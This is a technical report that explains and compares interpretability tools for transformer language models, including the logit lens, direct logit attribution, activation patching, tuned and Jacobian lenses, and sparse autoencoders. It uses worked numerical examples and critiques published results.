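# Interpretability tools that need no pretrained dictionary, compared with sparse autoencoders

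## What each tool needs and what kind of answer it gives

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and scores every piece of text that could come next. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. Because nobody writes that computation by hand, knowing how a model was trained is not enough to explain how it arrives at a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the computation itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and uses only pairs of inputs and outputs.

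Some interpretability tools need only the model and some prompts. Others also need a dictionary, a large set of directions learned in a separate training run, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A new or privately fine-tuned model may have no published dictionary. Both kinds of tools need the model's weights. Neither kind works through a text-only interface, which returns only the final output, not the model's intermediate values.

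### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. From then on it keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. After layer $\ell$ the residual stream is simply a sum:

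$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the original token, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the vectors that the attention and MLP halves of layer $k$ add. Because these terms are summed, a researcher can remove or replace one and rerun the later layers on the result.

The attention half of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head takes information from the residual stream at one token and writes it into the residual stream at another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) half processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and compresses the list back down. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions.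 In this report, "component" means any part that one can study alone, whether a head, an MLP layer or a neuron, and "activation" means any vector or number the model computes while processing an input.

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The computation from tokens to logits is called a forward pass. A backward pass runs in the opposite direction and computes gradients, which measure how sensitive a chosen output number is to a tiny change in each activation.

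Among newer models, Llama 3 shares parts of the computation between attention heads, and DeepSeek-V3 splits its MLPs into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token. The layers in both models still add their outputs to a residual stream, so the tools still apply, but a researcher has to decide again what counts as a component.

### One sentence, its partner and a number

Most of the tools are easiest to follow on a single prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this form in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They called the task indirect object identification. It makes a good example because a person can write down a rule that solves it (give the name that is not the subject of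 the last clause) and because the answer is one token.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

Anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name, cancels out of the logit difference. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$).

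The measure does not take any other word into account. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, which leaves about half for the rest of the vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same kind of sentence, presumably because it counts a success only when the right name is more probable than every other token. Both figures are relevant to whether the model answers correctly.

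Several tools compare two runs, so the prompt needs a partner. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make one by replacing the second mention of the subject with the other name. That gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and now the right answer is "John". The original is the clean prompt and the altered one is the corrupted prompt, though the corrupted prompt is a perfectly good sentence. The two have the same number of tokens and differ in one of them. If the metric stays "Mary minus John" throughout, it should come out positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda put the result of an intervention on a scale between the two:

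$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 in the clean run and −3.6 in the corrupted run. An intervention on the corrupted run that raises the difference to 0 scores 0.5, and the model then assigns the two names equal probability. A score of 1 means the intervention fully restored the clean behaviour.

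The choice of partner prompt determines what an experiment can detect. Both prompts above contain two names, one of them repeated, in an English sentence about giving. A head that responds only to some name occurring twice has the same activation in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other partners. Having "Alice", who appears nowhere else in the sentence, give the drink removes the repetition and so exposes components that respond to it. "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes the answer but keeps it in first position, which separates components that track the name itself from those that track its position. Changing all the names detects the widest range of components.

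### Reading an activation and changing it

We can ask two questions about the residual stream at the last token, "to", halfway through the model: what information does it contain, and does the model use that information to produce "Mary"? Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network and can also silence or stimulate each one. Recording helps answer the first question, but answering the second requires intervening in the network and observing how the output changes.

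A model may carry information that it never uses later. Barez and colleagues give this as a central weakness of probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict some label from activations. In the sentences of Wang and colleagues, for example, a probe might well recover the word "store" from the residual stream at "to", even though the place is chosen at random and the right name does not depend on it. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the label. High accuracy shows that the information is available to the probe, but much published work has claimed more than that.

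Intervention has the opposite limitation. If swapping one head's output restores "Mary", then that output matters to the difference between the prompts, but it could contain the name, the name's position, or a signal that "John" is the repeated one. Wang and colleagues therefore used both approaches. They first used an intervention to find a few late heads with a strong direct effect on the logit difference. They then read the attention of these heads and found that the three most helpful ones placed an average weight of 0.59 on the right name. Finally, they tested whether such a head, made to look at a given name, would push that name into the top five predictions. It did so more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The description "copies the name it attends to" did not have strong support until this last test.

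An intervention that leaves the output unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it, because the model may have used the activation but also had another way to reach the same answer.

### Superposition and dictionaries

The methods so far start with a concept and search for the parts of the network that match it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes this approach from reverse engineering, which divides the network into parts and tries to work out what each one does. Reverse engineering needs parts that can be understood on their own. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but they are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests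 and Korean text. Attention heads have the same problem, according to *Open Problems*.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses colour as an example. If one dimension stands for red and another for blue, purple lies at (1,1), so two dimensions represent three colours. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can produce such an arrangement without it being built in. They trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five,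 spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

Features arranged as a regular pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so an active feature also registers on each neighbour at about 0.31 of its strength ($\cos 72°$). The network's nonlinear step can filter out these faint false signals if features seldom occur together, but the errors add up when several occur at once. Interference is much less of a problem in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

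If this is right, the units worth reading are directions, and a dictionary is an attempt to list them. It approximates each activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i(x)$ states how active that feature is. For any one input nearly all the $f_i$ should be zero, so that a short list of features describes the activation. An SAE learns the directions by practising to rebuild activations from few active features. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way, using 8 billion recorded activations, and people then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

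Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. In it, a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty in A but must split its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two situations, even though no superposition is involved. So a dictionary may usefully describe a model's activations without listing the model's own units.

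### What each tool requires

The table runs from the least preparation to the most.

| Needed besides the weights | Tool | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes only | Logit lens: apply the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an earlier layer | Reading: which tokens does this layer already favour? |
| Forward passes only | Ablation: replace a component's contribution with zero, an average or a resampled value | Changing: does the output depend on this component? |
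| Forward passes only | Activation patching: replace an activation with its value from another run | Changing: does this activation carry the difference between the two prompts? |
| Gradients | Attribution patching: estimate many patching results at once | Changing, but estimated |
| Labelled or contrasting prompts | Difference-in-means vector; probe | Reading: is a named property present? |
| A light fit per layer | Tuned lens; Jacobian lens (J-lens) | Reading, in layers where the logit lens does badly |
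| A trained dictionary | SAE | Reading: which learned features are active? |

The amount of training a tool needs is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. Activation patching needs no training and gives a causal result. An SAE needs by far the most, but its output only describes the model's activations until someone edits a feature and observes the effect. Difference-in-means vectors can also be used to test causal effects, because a researcher can add one to the residual stream as well as measure activations along it.

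Tools that need no pretrained dictionary can still need other inputs. The logit lens runs on any single prompt, but patching needs a matched pair of prompts and a metric, which are the hard part for many behaviours. A metric can compare the tokens "Mary" and "John", but flattery spread over three paragraphs has no such pair of answers. Barez and colleagues note that most methods of this type still explain the choice of one specific token. Ablation needs a value to put in the component's place. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary task sentences would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated.

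Patching every head of GPT-2 small separately takes 144 patched runs for one pair of prompts. According to Barez and colleagues, a gradient-based approximation of patching covers every connection between components in two forward passes and one backward pass. The approximation is linear, so it can miss effects that are not proportional to the size of the change.

Difference-in-means vectors and probes need labeled examples, which take more human effort than computing time because someone must name a property and collect examples with and without it. A difference-in-means vector is the average activation over examples with the property minus the average over those without it. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations. The two fitted lenses need no labels and learn from ordinary text. The tuned lens uses a small map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction.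 The J-lens averages, over many prompts and positions, how a small change at one layer alters the final layer. This requires backward passes but no training target.

An SAE needs neither a matched pair nor a named property to start, and this is the main benefit of the compute spent training it. Someone has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it and deciding what they have in common.

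## Reading intermediate predictions with the logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which ranks the vocabulary as though the remaining layers did not exist. A single forward pass is enough to produce these rankings for every layer and token position.

### Running the lens

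To run it on the sentence about Mary and John:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the residual stream after each layer. The position to look at first is the last token, "to", because the model predicts the next word from there.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to each saved vector.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix to get the logits.
4. Sort the logits. Record the top five or ten tokens, and also the rank and probability of any token of interest, here "Mary" and "John".

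In symbols, the reading after layer $\ell$ is

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $h_\ell$ the residual stream. Some descriptions leave out the normalisation, including the formula that Barez and colleagues print. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains why it belongs there: training fits the unembedding matrix to vectors that have already passed through the final normalisation, so a raw vector is on the wrong scale.

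The effect can be seen in a small invented model with the vocabulary "Mary", "John" and "store", a two-dimensional residual stream, and an unembedding matrix with rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). Like many recent models, it normalises a vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. If the residual stream after a middle layer is (7, 1), the root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, so the normalised vector is (1.4, 0.2). Later layers change the stream to (5, 5), which normalises to (1, 1).

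| | Mary | John | store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, logit | 1.6 | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Middle layer, probability | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Final layer, logit | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Final layer, probability | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

"Mary" is already ahead at the middle layer, but only narrowly. Without the normalisation, the middle-layer logits would be 8, 6 and −7, and "Mary" would appear to have a probability of 88%. Skipping the normalisation doesn't change the order of the tokens in this example, but it may in a real model, because there the normalisation also multiplies each dimension by its own learned weight.

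The opposite mistake is to normalise twice, which can happen because some software returns the last layer's vector already normalised. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, normalises only vectors that have not already been normalised. It also takes two readings per layer, before the attention half and before the MLP half. If support for the correct count falls between two consecutive readings, the half-layer between them is the place to look for the cause.

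For multiple-choice questions, *The Hard Decision Layer* records only the logits of the option letters. This makes the plots much easier to read, but it can mislead, because "B" may be well ahead of "A", "C" and "D" at a layer where all four letters rank in the thousands in the full vocabulary. These ranks are worth recording too.

### What the readings look like

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 with experiments on GPT-2. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. In later layers, the top tokens were often wrong but sensible, such as "enormous" or "massive" after the words "GPT-3, an", and they moved gradually towards the model's final prediction. The readings almost never resembled the input word at the same position.

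One of these experiments used a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The word was available at the earlier position all along, and attention can copy from there at any layer, but a reading at one position does not show information still stored at another.

More recently, *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applied the lens to a model that can listen and speak at the same time. In this readout, the user is saying "explain their pros and cons", and the middle column lists tokens the lens gave at intermediate layers while the model was only listening.

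| Word the user has just said | Tokens at intermediate layers | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| explain | why, how, personal | their |
| their | own, pro | pros |
| pros | and | and |
| and | con, cons | cons |

Three of the four rows show a prediction of the user's next word or a fragment of it. These are selected examples, so they illustrate good readings but don't measure how common such readings are.

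*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often each layer's prediction matched the final layer's in two models that take audio input. A prediction counted as a match if its top three tokens included the token that the final layer ranked first. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the match rate reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed from layer 21 towards 100%. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19, rose sharply at layer 21 and soon approached 100%. The partial readability of Qwen2.5-Omni's middle layers therefore did not carry over to Kimi-Audio.

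Readings from across the layers can also be useful without anyone inspecting the tokens. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) computed several numbers from each layer's reading, including its entropy (how widely it spreads probability over the vocabulary) and the rank of the token the model eventually produced. They trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the model's answer to a trivia question was right. Across six models, the classifier was correct 73–78% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 57–74%. The gain was 19 percentage points for Llama 2 13B but only 4 for Gemma 2 9B. For Llama 3 8B, asking the model how confident it was in its answer worked slightly better than the lens.

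### Splitting a logit among components

The logit lens reads the running total in the residual stream. Direct logit attribution reads each addition to that total separately. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this is possible because the final logit is a linear function of the summed layer outputs, so it splits into one term per component. For the difference between two tokens:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \sum_c \frac{(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})\cdot c}{\sigma}$$

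Here $c$ runs over the token embedding and the output of every head and MLP. The vectors $w_{\text{Mary}}$ and $w_{\text{John}}$ are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix, with the learned weights of the final normalisation multiplied in. The scale $\sigma$ is the number by which the final normalisation divided the vector in that run. (Some models also subtract the vector's average and add constant terms, neither of which prevents the split.)

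Suppose a model has one layer with two heads, and the terms come out like this:

| Source | Contribution to "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 |
| Head A | 2.0 |
| Head B | −0.5 |
| MLP | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.5 |

Head A contributes most of the preference for "Mary", the MLP adds to it, and head B favours "John". A logit lens applied between the attention half and the MLP half, using the same scale, would give 0.2 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.7. A reader could not tell from that total alone that the two heads push in opposite directions.

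*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that, on factual questions, the method often attributes most of the correct token's advantage to a single layer, which is then a good candidate for closer study. However, the attribution covers only what a component adds directly to the final sum. A head that detects the repeated name and passes this on to a later head may score close to zero even if the task fails without it. Finding such heads requires activation patching.

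Treating $\sigma$ as fixed is also a problem, because the final normalisation computes its scale from the whole residual stream, so changing one component changes the factor applied to all the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how ablating a component shrinks the residual stream, which makes the normalisation amplify whatever remains. In the invented model, the terms left after removing head A add up to 0.5, so direct logit attribution predicts a drop of 2.0. But if removing the head also lowers the scale to 0.8 of its old value, the remaining difference becomes 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63, and the real drop is about 1.9.

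The error is small in that case, but it can be large in others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the two calculations across all the attention heads of a GPT-2-family model. It measured the true direct effect by subtracting a head's output from the final residual stream, normalising again and recording the change in the logits. The estimates with a fixed scale were off by 49% of the true effect on average (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In versions of the model without this normalisation, the two calculations agreed exactly.

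An average error of about half can change the order of the heads in a table of contributions. The exact calculation takes little compute because it reuses vectors from the original run. It needs no new forward pass and adds only one subtraction, one normalisation and one multiplication per head. Direct logit attribution is fine for drawing up a shortlist, but the exact calculation should replace it for any head that a conclusion depends on.

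### Checks on an unfamiliar model

The simplest check is that the reading after the last layer matches the model's own output to within rounding error. If it does not, the code probably leaves out the normalisation, applies it twice or takes the vector from the wrong place.

After that, measure how far each layer's reading is from the final prediction. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

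$$D_\ell = \sum_t p_{\text{final}}(t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{final}}(t)}{p_\ell(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the invented three-token model it is 0.19 at the middle layer, which is low, since the reading already has the right token first and the probabilities are not far off.

Averaging this divergence over a hundred or so ordinary texts gives a curve that can be plotted by layer. A steady fall suggests that the lens works over much of the model's depth. If the curve stays high and drops only in the last layer or two, earlier readings deserve little trust. A high divergence can mean that the lens misreads the layer or that the model has not computed the answer yet. The predicted tokens help distinguish these cases. If the lens assigns high probability to an absurd token, the layer is probably storing its information in a form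 the unembedding matrix does not fit. A flat distribution is compatible with either explanation.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses another measure, settling depth. This is the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same as the final top token, divided by the number of the last layer. In a model with layers 0 to 31, a token that settles at layer 24 has a depth of 24/31 ≈ 0.77. The paper saves only the 256 most probable tokens per layer and gives missing tokens a probability of one in a billion before computing the divergence. This saves a lot of storage, but the result depends partly on the probability chosen for missing tokens, so it is not comparable with a divergence over the full vocabulary.

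Some tokens rank high at a given layer whatever the input. A researcher can find them by running the lens on a few hundred unrelated prompts, such as recipes, tax advice and computer code, and listing the most common top-ten tokens at each layer. If "Mary" appears in the top ten at layer 15 for both the drinks sentence and a soup recipe, its appearance is not evidence about the drinks sentence. A fairer measure is how much better a token ranks on the prompt under study than it usually does at that layer. This comparison matters most when a researcher is searching for a word that a fine-tuned model has learned to hide, because they are looking for anything unusual and will always find some odd tokens.

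Unrelated prompts do not catch every false success. Suppose the task is to name the colour of an object, and a layer counts as correct when the right colour is among its top ten tokens. A layer that ranks all the common colours highly will score well even if it does not distinguish a banana from a tomato. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found this problem with probes on a task that had only about eight colours as answers. The probes put the right colour in their top ten 82–88% of the time, but control probes trained on randomly reassigned colours scored 88–99%, so the first result was no evidence that the probes had found the object's colour. The equivalent check for the lens is to score each prompt's reading against the answers to other prompts, since only the margin over that score is informative.

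### Early layers, long words and images

Even on a model that passes these checks, the lens usually reveals little in the early layers. It relies on intermediate vectors having the same format as the output layer's usual input, and Barez and colleagues point out that early representations may have a very different format. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, restricts its lens analysis to the last ten layers. In some models, the problem extends well beyond the early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Fitted lenses are an attempt to correct this.

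The lens can also show only single tokens. If a tokenizer splits "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", then for a layer that represents a belfry, the lens may at best rank "b" highly, which readers are unlikely to connect with a belfry. A concept such as "the user is probably joking" has no token. A smaller problem is that "Mary" with a space before it and "Mary" without one are usually different tokens, so a search for either should include the other.

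A logit lens reading is a prediction of the next token, which may have little to do with what the current position represents. This is a real problem with images. A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches and feeds each one to the language model as a vector at its own position, called a "visual token". *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to pictures of written text. On a patch that showed the word "couch", the lens gave "potato", which is a reasonable prediction of the next word but a wrong description of the patch.

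Their alternative, LatentLens, compares the vector for an image patch with vectors the same language model produces when processing captions. They ran about three million captions through the model and stored the vectors of individual words in context at eight layers. For each patch, they looked up the most similar stored vectors. For instance, a patch of a church tower matched the word "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks.

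GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words fitted the patch or something else in the picture. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers studied, it accepted 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 24% with the logit lens, and 32% when the patches were compared with the model's input embeddings. In the nine models that the researchers assembled themselves, the logit lens stayed below 25% in the lower layers but improved greatly near the output, reaching 60–80% in late layers of the models built on the language model OLMo.

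I would not read the 68% as the share of patches that LatentLens describes correctly.

The judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image, and the stored vectors come from photo captions, so even a poor match is likely to be a word for something visible. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may affect the judgments. The two largest general-purpose models outside the Molmo family did much worse, at 33–35%. Still, the gap between 24% and 68% is strong evidence that a patch that is unreadable with the logit lens often contains information in another form.

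LatentLens needs no training, but it needs a stored collection for each language model. Building one took about 13 hours, including roughly two hours of GPU computation, and storing it took 26 GB. A random 1% of the collection took up about 250 MB and did nearly as well in a test on three models (67% of visual tokens, compared with 72% for the full collection).

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

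A token that ranks first at layer 10 may have no influence on the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers can overwrite it. The lens doesn't show whether any later layer used the token before then, so finding out requires an intervention, as with any reading.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* examines the opposite case, in which a model uses something the lens does not show. Nadaf tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 12 tasks, including giving a country's capital and a word's opposite, plural and first letter. For each task, he averaged the activations on 15 prompts that included worked examples and subtracted the average on the same 15 questions without examples. He then added this difference-in-means vector to the residual stream on new questions without examples, trying many layers and strengths, and checked whether the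 model now answered correctly.

Nadaf separately ran the logit lens on the questions without the added vector. He counted the lens as successful on a task if the right token reached the top ten in more than 10% of cases at its best layer, and steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both succeeded in 58, only the lens in 3, and only steering in 10, though a second count in the same paper puts that last figure at 14. He stresses the example of capitals on the base version of Llama. Adding the vector at layer 4 produced 88% accuracy with the best wording of the question and 66.5% averaged over eight wordings, but the capital was in the lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time.

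That comparison is weaker than it looks. Without the vector, Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time, so there was little for the lens to detect. Its best reading came at layer 32 of 32, where the lens gives the model's own next-token ranking. Nadaf also ran the lens after adding the vector, and the best reading was still only 7.8%. But the steering test accepted the capital anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens test checked only one position. A model that produces a quotation mark or "the city of" before "Paris" would pass the steering test and fail the lens test. Nadaf also claims that steering matched or beat the lens on every task and model, but in the paper's own results for English–Spanish translation on the base version of Mistral, the lens reached 100% and steering 92%.

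Nadaf's test of the vectors themselves is more convincing, because it does not depend on where the answer appears. He applied the normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to each vector and looked at the top 50 tokens. Even for tasks with more than 90% steering accuracy, such as past tenses and plurals, these included fragments like "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, only 0.3–3.5% of the 50 tokens, depending on the model, were a correct answer to any question in the task. The vector for capitals is the same for every country, so it could not be expected to favour Paris in particular, but it did not favour the names of capitals in general either. Nadaf concludes that the vectors act as instructions for a computation that later layers carry out. Even if that description is wrong, judging steering vectors by their top tokens would mean discarding some that work.

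Nadaf also trained small nonlinear probes on the 10 combinations in which only steering had succeeded, and they recovered the answer in 5 of them. The clearest case is the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma. The lens ranked the correct letter in its top ten at most 8.1% of the time. A probe at layer 38 of 42 was 91.2% accurate on words outside its training set, while a control probe with randomly reassigned letters reached 34.6%. The activations encoded the letter, but in a form that the unembedding matrix does not turn into a high logit for the next token. In the other five combinations, the probes did no better than their controls or failed outright, so either the information was missing or the probes were too weak to find it.

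## Fitted lenses for layers the logit lens reads badly

The logit lens works only where an intermediate layer uses the same directions for the same tokens as the last layer does. To see what happens otherwise, take a model with a two-dimensional residual stream and two tokens. The unembedding matrix has the row (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B, and a middle layer produces $h = (1, 0)$. The logit lens gives A a logit of 1 and B a logit of 0, so it reads A. (The normalisation would only rescale both numbers.) But suppose the remaining layers rotate every vector by 90 degrees:

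$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Rh = (0, 1)$$

The model then outputs B. The middle layer already contained everything that determined this output, but the lens decoded it incorrectly because it left out the rotation.

A fitted lens puts a linear map in the place of the skipped layers:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the case where $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero. In the example, $M_\ell = R$ gives the right reading. Real layers are nonlinear, and their effect on a vector depends on the rest of the text, so no single matrix can replace them exactly. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens choose the matrix by different standards, and they often show different words for the same activation.

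### Matching the final prediction

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 because the logit lens failed on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens has a trained matrix and offset for each layer. Training runs ordinary text through the frozen model and adjusts both to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. This is the same quantity, $D_\ell$, used to check the logit lens.

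In the two-token model, training would find the rotation if the texts produced vectors pointing in various directions. If every text produced (1, 0), training could instead leave the matrix at the identity and learn the offset (−1, 1). That lens would fit the training texts equally well, but for a vector such as (−1, 0) it would still give B when the model outputs A.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a large model when they fitted a tuned lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the first third of the layers, the lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and without the offset its readings were almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens predicted the output better at these layers, but the improvement came from the offset, which is the same for every input. Anyone who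 fits a tuned lens can repeat this check by setting the offset to zero and seeing whether the interesting tokens remain.

### Averaging the effect of a small change

Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as an alternative. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities: here, entry $(i, j)$ states how much the $i$th number of a final-layer vector changes when the $j$th number of an earlier vector changes slightly. The J-lens averages these matrices. If $L$ is the last layer and $t$ and $s$ are token positions, then

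$$J_\ell = \mathrm{average}_{\,s \ge t}\;\frac{\partial h_L(s)}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

The average runs over every position $t$ in a text, over that position and all later ones as $s$, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text. The reading then uses $J_\ell$ as its matrix, with no offset:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

For the rotation, the Jacobian is $R$ itself, so the J-lens reads B. Suppose instead that the later layers rotate the vector in half the contexts and leave it unchanged in the other half. The average of the two matrices turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), a tie between A and B, although the model outputs only one of them in any context. A J-lens reading therefore lists the words that an activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts, and is not a forecast of the next token.

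Computing $J_\ell$ takes one forward pass per text, followed by one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream. Each backward pass starts from that dimension at all positions of the final layer at once and yields one row of each earlier layer's matrix. Starting from all positions sums the effects on later tokens instead of averaging them, but for texts of equal length this changes only the scale, which the final normalisation removes. Averaging the rows over positions and texts then gives $J_\ell$. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readings.

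### Swapping concepts along lens directions

The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one direction in the residual stream for each vocabulary token. They can be used to change the model's activations as well as to read them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

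The exchange works as follows. Put the vectors for the two tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$, compute the activation's coordinates along them, and swap the coordinates:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Suppose "spider" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "ant" has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The activation contains 3 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the swap, the activation is (2.8, 2.4, 5), which contains 1 unit of "spider", 3 units of "ant" and the same remainder. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors are not orthogonal. An inner product with the "ant" vector would give 2.8 units of "ant" in the original activation instead of 1.

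Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such directions control what a model reports. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. They swapped the model's choice for an item outside its ten most likely answers. With J-lens vectors, the new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials.

They then repeated the swap with vectors obtained without the lens. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into its J-space component, which is the part that a positive combination of 16 J-lens vectors could reproduce, and a remainder, then scaled both to the same size. The J-space component made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping along it brought the new item into the top five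 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

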